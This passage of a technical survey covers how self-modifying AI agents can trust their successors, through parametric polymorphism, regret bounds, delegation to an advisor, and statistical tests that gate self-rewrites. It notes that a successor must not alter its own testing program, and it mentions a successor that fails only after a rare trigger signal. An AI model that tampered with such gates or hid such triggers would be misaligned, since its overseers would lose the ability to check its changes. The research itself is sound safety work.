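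In the digit example, consistency is enough because a calculation can refute a false claim about parity. It is not enough if the successor has to prove that something will eventually happen. Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent but proves that a contradiction exists, and no finite calculation can refute this claim. For such goals, each theory in the chain has to prove that the next one proves no false existence claims. Each handover still uses up one theory in the chain.

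### One theory with an unknown number in it

*Parametric polymorphism*, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013 and Fallenstein and Soares took up in 2014, tries to stop the loss by giving every agent the same theory. In simplified form, the theory T<sub>κ</sub> is Peano arithmetic with a new symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, plus one rule for every sentence φ:

if κ > 0 and T<sub>κ</sub> proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

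The theory is true whatever number κ stands for. The rule has no effect when κ is 0. If T<sub>κ</sub> is true when κ is n, then everything it proves is true when κ is n, so the rule holds when κ is n + 1. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the theory proves "if T<sub>κ</sub> proves φ, then φ" only on the condition that κ is above 0, and κ might be 0.

Now let each agent accept an option only if T<sub>κ</sub> proves "if anybody names a parity within the next κ handovers, it will be right". The predecessor can approve of waiting as follows.

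1. The successor will accept an option only if T<sub>κ</sub> proves this statement for it, counting handovers from the successor's day.
2. If κ > 0, the rule implies that any parity named within κ − 1 handovers of the successor's day will be right.
3. Deferring uses one handover, so this covers every parity named within κ handovers from today.
4. If κ = 0, there is nothing to show, because the predecessor itself names no parity.

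The successor can use the same theory and the same argument, so any number of handovers can follow without any agent needing a weaker theory. Anyone who accepts the argument that T<sub>κ</sub> is true can conclude that the parity an agent names after a million handovers will be right. The agents can prove this only for κ handovers ahead, so they cannot certify a goal that concerns the whole future.

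The horizon creates a problem for tasks that must be finished. The criterion above is satisfied even if nobody ever names a parity, so it permits the endless postponement of the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agents must also prove "if κ is at least *m*, somebody will name a parity within κ handovers". If the successor proves this for *m* = 5, the rule gives the predecessor the same statement only for *m* = 6. Each agent must therefore use a smaller *m* than the one before it, and an agent with *m* = 0 must answer at once. Starting from *m* = 100, the agents can postpone the answer 100 times, which is as many handovers as the chain of theories allowed.

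## Regret bounds and statistical tests of a successor

Proofs of limited length give exact answers about a successor, but only if the predecessor can state and prove what it needs in a formal theory. An agent that learns from data usually can't, but some results give a formula for how large its errors may be after a given amount of experience. Regret bounds limit how much a learning agent loses over time compared with the best policy. Statistical tests compare a proposed successor with the present agent on sampled tasks before the handover.

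### Estimators and forecasters

When a problem is too hard to solve exactly, Vanessa Kosoy's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) treats its answer as a random variable and studies how well an efficient algorithm can estimate the expected value. An estimator is optimal if no polynomial-time algorithm has a lower average squared error, apart from a difference within a class of functions chosen in advance. For example, an estimator that always answers 0.5 for the parity of a very remote digit has an average squared error of 0.25, and it is optimal if no efficient algorithm does noticeably better. Kosoy proves that such estimators exist for some kinds of problem and behave in many ways like ordinary probabilities.

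The class of functions gives a rate of convergence, which asymptotic equality does not, but the predecessor also needs the constant to bound the error on a given day. Suppose the class contains every function that stays below some constant multiple of 1/*n*. Then both 1/*n* and 1,000,000/*n* belong to it. On day 1,000 the first is 0.001 and the second is 1,000, which is useless as a bound on an error that cannot exceed 1. The error is also an average over many questions, so the estimate for one digit may be much worse.

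Kosoy's later work on forecasting uses *incomplete models*, which constrain part of what will happen and leave the rest open. "Every even-numbered bit will be 1" is an incomplete model of a sequence of bits. A Bayesian who mixes complete models can fail to learn it. Suppose one model in the mixture predicts every odd bit correctly and so gains nearly all the weight, but occasionally gives the next even bit a 90% chance of being 0. Each such mistake divides its weight by 10 relative to a model that predicts the even bits correctly and guesses the odd ones. Each odd bit doubles its relative weight, so four odd bits more than make up for a mistake, and it can repeat the mistake forever.

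Kosoy's forecaster works much like a logical inductor. It chooses forecasts from which a large combination of gamblers cannot profit, and one of these gamblers bets only on the even bits. If an incomplete model on the forecaster's list is true, the forecasts converge to what the model implies. The theorem gives no date, but the construction yields a bound, much as the logical induction algorithm caps each trader's profit. Give gambler *k* a weight ξ(*k*) in the combination, and spread that weight over copies of the gambler with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, in shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The average budget is then $2. A gambler whose losses always stay below $1 can never be ahead by more than

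$2 / (ξ(*k*) · 1/2),

where the 1/2 is the share of its copies with a budget above $1. For a weight of 0.01 this is $400. If the gambler earns at least 10 cents whenever the forecast is off by some fixed amount, the forecast can be off by that much at most 4,000 times.

A bound on the number of mistakes does not limit when they happen, and the 4,000th may come after a trillion days. So a predecessor on day 1,000 knows the most it can lose in total from this kind of error, but not whether today's forecast is one of the bad ones. Kosoy has argued that no learner can guarantee a single date by which it will have learned every possible pattern, because two models that first differ on day one trillion make the same predictions until then. The date has to depend on the learner's initial weight on the true pattern. Kosoy expected that someone could prove a cumulative bound on the gap between the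 forecasts and what a true incomplete model implies.

Critics of the asymptotic criterion point out that if the logical induction algorithm stopped adding traders after the first 10<sup>100</sup>, it would no longer be a logical inductor, yet its prices would not change during anyone's lifetime. Meeting the criterion therefore makes no difference to those prices. There is also a proof that, for a theory such as Peano arithmetic, no program can compute for every sentence a day after which the sentence's price stays within 1/4 of its limit. Provable sentences have limit 1 and refutable ones have limit 0, so checking the price on that day would separate the two groups, which no program can do for such a theory.

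### Learning to avoid irreversible errors

Most regret bounds assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) drops that assumption. Suppose that in one possible world, action *a* earns 1 per step and action *b* leads to a state that earns nothing forever, which Kosoy calls a *trap*. In another possible world, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't safely find out by trying an action, because the wrong one would trap it permanently.

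Kosoy gives the agent an advisor, to whom it can delegate any single action. The agent starts with *N* hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. One of them must be true. The advisor must be *ε-sane*, which means that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and that in every state it takes some long-run optimal action with probability above ε.

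1. At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis at random, according to its present probabilities, and adopts a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise it delegates and watches. The hypothesis it drew gives the advisor a probability above ε of taking the action, and some other hypothesis gives a probability of 0. Whatever the advisor does is therefore evidence against one of them.
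4. After each step it updates its probabilities and discards hypotheses that have become too unlikely.

Regret here means the expected discounted utility that the agent loses compared with the optimal policy, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, Kosoy proves that

regret < C · [*N*<sup>6</sup> · ln *N* · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1)]<sup>1/4</sup> · (1 − γ)<sup>1/4</sup>.

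A is the number of actions, and τ is roughly how many steps' worth of reward the agent can lose through a recoverable mistake. C is a constant that does not depend on the problem, but the theorem does not give its value. The number of delegations typically grows no faster than (1 − γ)<sup>−1/4</sup>, so the agent delegates a shrinking share of its decisions to the advisor as its horizon grows.

With C = 1, two hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and τ = 1, the bound is 5.7 · (1 − γ)<sup>1/4</sup>. The agent's horizon in steps is defined as 1/(1 − γ).

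| Guaranteed regret | Horizon needed with 2 hypotheses | Horizon needed with 100 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 (no information) | 1,100 | 1.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| below 0.1 | 11 million | 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| below 0.01 | 110 billion | 1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

These horizons are long, but every quantity in the bound except C is explicit. The agent must fix its parameters for a particular γ in advance, and the bound covers the agent's whole life as seen from the first step. The expected loss from step *t* on can therefore be as large as the regret divided by γ<sup>t−1</sup>, as for the ε-optimizers of Tětek and colleagues. With a regret of 0.1 and a horizon of 11 million steps, the bound guarantees nothing after about 25 million steps.

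None of these three results is a tiling theorem. The estimators and the forecaster do not choose actions. The delegating agent does, but its own program is not part of the environment in Kosoy's model, so it never has to compare itself with a rewritten version. Delegating a decision to the advisor is somewhat like leaving it to a successor, but the theorem assumes that the advisor is sane, which a predecessor would want to establish about its successor.

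### Betting against a proposed successor

A predecessor that cannot prove its successor's competence may be able to measure it by comparing their answers on the same tasks. The comparison uses only the tasks that exactly one of them gets right, and each counts as a win or a loss for the successor. If the successor is no better than the predecessor, a win is at most as likely as a loss.

A test can keep a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 after every win and by 0.5 after every loss. For a candidate that is exactly as good as the predecessor, the average factor is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes fair bets. If the gambler stops on reaching $20, he still has at most $1 on average, so he reaches $20 with probability at most 1/20. The candidate's score therefore reaches 20 with probability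 at most 0.05. In general, the score of such a candidate reaches 1/α with probability at most α, which is known as *Ville's inequality*.

The test is *anytime-valid*, meaning its guarantee holds even if the tester checks the score after every task and stops at any point. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if the tester keeps checking and stops at the first good result.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies this test to agents that rewrite their own prompts. With a threshold of 20, a candidate passes after eight wins in a row (1.5<sup>8</sup> ≈ 25.6), or after ten wins and one loss. The test misses small improvements because, with these factors, the score tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks on which the two agents' results differ. A candidate that wins 55% of them is better but will usually fail.

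ZayxShawn, an independent researcher, compared the betting test with the common rule of keeping any change that raises the score on a small fixed set of tasks, in this case 40. The agents were small language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In one experiment, the proposed changes included one large improvement and many useless ones. The common rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30–42% of them brought no gain on 120 new problems. The betting test accepted only the real improvement. When no real improvement was available, the common rule still accepted 13–21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points. Each figure averages only five runs.

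The guarantee covers one candidate at a time. If an agent tests 1,000 candidates, ten of which are real improvements, and the test detects half of those, the agent accepts five real improvements. It may also accept up to 5% of the other 990, or about 50. In that case, about ten in eleven of its new versions would be no better than the ones they replaced, even though every test was valid. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the bound does not cover a whole run. The proof also assumes that each task is a fair trial of the candidate. That assumption may fail when the agent designed the candidate using results from the same tasks.

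### Dividing the error over many replacements

The remedy is to give each test a share of a fixed total error. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, take their name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design of 2003 that rewrites itself only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. They replace the proof with a test. With a total error δ, the *k*-th test gets the level

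α<sub>k</sub> = δ / [*k*(*k* + 1)].

Since 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] = 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), these levels sum to δ over an infinite series. The table uses δ = 0.05 and the factors of 1.5 and 0.5 from above.

| Test | Level α<sub>k</sub> | Score needed | Wins in a row that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 40 | 10 |
| 2nd | 0.0083 | 120 | 12 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 202,000 | 31 |
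| 10,000th | 5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 53 |

The required score rises quickly, but the evidence needed rises only with the logarithm of *k*.

Wu and colleagues prove that the probability of *ever* accepting a candidate that is not an improvement is at most δ. The proof adds up the error levels of the tests, whose sum the agent fixes in advance, and the tests need not be independent. If every test measures the same kind of score, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected score never falls. With δ = 0.05, an agent can say before the first replacement that there is at most a 5% chance that any handover will have made things worse by day 1,000, or by any other day.

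The theorem requires the agent to freeze each candidate before drawing fresh tasks for the test, and to fix α<sub>k</sub> before seeing any results. Failed tests also use up their share of δ. A successor must not be able to change the testing program, the tasks or the record of how much of δ has been used. A certificate under the old rule does not authorize a new rule, so the agent cannot use this method to approve changes to the method itself. The Löbian obstacle also concerns the agent's trust in its own standard of evidence, and the designers avoid it here by keeping that standard fixed.

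The experiments show the trade-offs of the guarantee. In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds, the agent adjusted a numerical integration routine. A rule that accepted any change that looked better on eight samples made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. Wu and colleagues' rule made none and had a final success rate of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the first rule, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test for each candidate also made no mistakes and needed fewer evaluations than Wu and colleagues' rule. In another simulation, dividing the allowed error over the series cut the share of runs with a useless change from 3–4% to below 0.3%, but the agent ended with lower utility because it missed more real improvements. Nearly all the avoided errors were changes that would have neither helped nor harmed.

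In another test of the rule, an image classifier proposed two changes to itself. The first won 3,941 of the deciding images and lost 954, so the rule accepted it. The second, which the classifier trained from the improved version, won 401 and lost 405, so the rule rejected it.

### Guarantees inside a self-made loop

Biswa Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (July 2026) is about agents that produce their own training data, evaluations and components. The usual guarantees assume that these come from outside. In Sengupta's design, the language model stays fixed, and the agent may modify only a small component that picks among written instructions and its *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools and limits around the model. Five controllers propose and screen changes.

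The controller most relevant here tests changes to the agent's harness. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and computes a lower bound on the average gain, at an error level that shrinks with each test. It then subtracts a penalty for how the change alters what the agent will encounter. The penalty is the distance between the two versions' reward distributions, multiplied by a constant for how strongly the environment reacts. The controller accepts the change if the result is above a small negative tolerance, and otherwise keeps the old harness.

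The paper contains no new theorem. It takes all its bounds from earlier work and calls it an open conjecture whether they still hold when the agent generates its own proposals and data. The penalty is correct only if the designers know how strongly the environment reacts, and the method has no reliable way to measure this. The controller may also refuse every change indefinitely.

The experiments do not settle the conjecture. On 52 software repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the full system solved 28 instead of 24 with one strong model and 34 instead of 29 with another. Each result comes from a single run. Sengupta left the harness controller out of these runs because it took too long, so the results don't test it.

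### Tolerating some errors, and counting gains

Limiting the chance of accepting any bad change to 5% makes a test strict, so Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of bad changes among those the agent accepts. With a limit of 30% over 30 rounds, the default allots 0.01 to each round. The level of the next test is 0.01 times one more than the number of changes accepted so far. Before the first acceptance, the level is 0.01 and the candidate needs a score of 100. After five acceptances, the level is 0.06 and a score of about 17 is enough.

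The proof bounds how much each mistake adds to the bad share. If the agent accepts a bad candidate after *R* earlier acceptances, it will finish with at least *R* + 1 acceptances, so the mistake adds at most 1/(*R* + 1). The mistake has probability at most α, so the expected addition is at most α/(*R* + 1), which is the amount the rule charges to the budget. These charges total at most 30%.

Gao and colleagues let the agent reuse its test tasks and raise the bar for tasks it has seen before. Their proof assumes that this correction is at least as large as the bias from reuse, and they have no way to determine from data how large it must be. In experiments with two language models on three benchmarks, the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement fell from 45.6% under the common rule to 2.8% under theirs. Their rule's average gain was 24.8 percentage points, against 23.6 for the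 common rule and 22.4 for ZayxShawn's test. Of two versions of Wu and colleagues' rule, one accepted no changes in any run and the other accepted three in all.

But a change counts as bad in the theorem only if it lowers the expected score by at least a chosen tolerance, which was 0.10 in these experiments. Ten accepted changes in a row could each lower the expected score by 0.09, for a total of 0.90, without violating the guarantee. Wu and colleagues point out that statisticians have met the same problem in repeatedly updated medical software, where they call it *bio-creep*.

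Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, instead require each change to be better by a known amount. They separate what a candidate gains on tasks that the present agent fails from what it may lose on tasks that the agent already solves. Let Z be the present failure rate. The rule accepts a candidate if the estimated gain on failed tasks is at least *g*, the estimated average change on solved tasks is at most *d*, and

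Δ = *g* − e<sub>1</sub> − (1 − Z + e<sub>2</sub>)(*d* + e<sub>3</sub>) > 0,

where e<sub>1</sub>, e<sub>2</sub> and e<sub>3</sub> bound the errors of the three estimates. Suppose the agent fails 40% of its tasks, *g* is 0.10, *d* is 0.05, and the errors are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. Then Δ = 0.08 − 0.62 × 0.06, or about 0.043.

With probability at least 1 − β, where β is the sum of the error probabilities at all steps, the final agent beats the first by at least the sum of the Δs. Five such changes therefore guarantee a gain of about 0.21, even though each candidate depends on the earlier ones. The self-trust theorems lack a bound like this, which the agent can compute when it decides. The bound requires fresh reference data after each change. If the mix of tasks drifts, Cai and colleagues subtract the accumulated drift.

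The rule cannot approve candidates above a certain score, because it counts the whole permitted change on solved tasks as a possible loss. With *d* = 0.05, a failure rate of 5% and total estimation errors of 0.05, it cannot approve anything once the expected score reaches about 0.90. Cai and colleagues show that a rule that measures each candidate's actual losses can approve candidates at higher scores, but near the maximum score the remaining gains are small and take many more tests to confirm.

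### How long a tested agent can keep improving

A budget with a finite sum may also halt improvement. The single-author preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers a gate that judges each modification from a fixed set of measured features. The features of safe and unsafe modifications overlap. If the probability of accepting an unsafe modification falls as 1/*n*<sup>p</sup> with *p* above 1, and the two groups are not too easy to tell apart, then the expected number of safe modifications accepted is also finite. The proof bounds the chance of accepting a safe modification by a constant times a power of the chance of accepting an unsafe one. With a suitable exponent, this bound also has a finite sum.

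The theorem does not cover some budgets that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), the form used in Sengupta's paper. But Scrivens also gives a limit for any finite series of modifications. Suppose the measurements of safe and unsafe modifications follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the gate may accept one unsafe modification on average in a million attempts. Even if all million modifications were safe, it would accept only about 87. This limit does not apply to a verifier that proves safety, because such a verifier can approve a fixed share of the safe modifications without ever accepting an unsafe one.

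Wu and colleagues' schedule falls as 1/*k*<sup>2</sup>, and by their analysis it has the same problem when each test can supply only a limited amount of evidence. If an agent tests every candidate on at most 40 tasks, a candidate that wins all 40 scores about 11 million. From the 744th test on, the required score is higher than that, so even a perfect candidate fails and the agent never changes again. If the agent instead adds about eleven tasks to each test every time the number of tests grows tenfold, a perfect candidate can always pass. A predecessor that wants both a fixed lifetime error and continuing improvement must therefore keep increasing the size of its tests.

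### Tasks that no test can include

In the digit example, suppose the agent has left one question to its later self every day since day 1. By day 1,000 it knows the outcome of the 500 questions that it deferred up to day 500. If its successors named the right parity in 300 of them, the observed share is 0.60, and waiting pays if the true share is above 5/9. At a true share of exactly 5/9, a result of 300 or more would have a probability of about 2.5%. A test at the 5% level therefore lets the predecessor conclude on day 1,000 that waiting is better than guessing. (The predecessor must have planned to look on that day. To check every day, it would need an anytime-valid test and somewhat more evidence.)

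The conclusion assumes that the 500 questions behave like independent draws from one population and that today's question belongs to it. Today's question may well differ, because its calculation will run from day 1,000 to day 2,000, and every calculation in the sample had ended by day 1,000. If the program runs out of memory on day 1,500, the sample would not show it. The predecessor also cannot add today's digit to the sample, because it would need to know the digit to score the successor's answer. A rewritten successor has no past record, so the predecessor can only test it by running it on old questions with today's resources.

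Rare situations cause a similar problem. The successor in the earlier example fails only after a signal that has a probability of 0.0001 in each task. A sample of 300 random tasks would have a 97% chance of not including the signal, and the predecessor would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Until then, the successor's average score would look excellent. Wu and colleagues also caution that a certificate for an average score does not limit catastrophic losses in rare cases.

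Kosoy's regret bound covers such situations because it compares the agent with the optimal policy over its whole discounted future, traps included. The bound relies on the agent starting with a finite list of hypotheses that contains the truth, and on an advisor who already knows which actions are safe. A statistical test needs neither the list nor the advisor, and it works on a successor that nobody can model, but its guarantee applies only to the frozen program that was tested, on tasks like those in the sample. If the successor keeps learning after the handover, the predecessor needs a new test for each later version, or a separate argument about how that version will learn.
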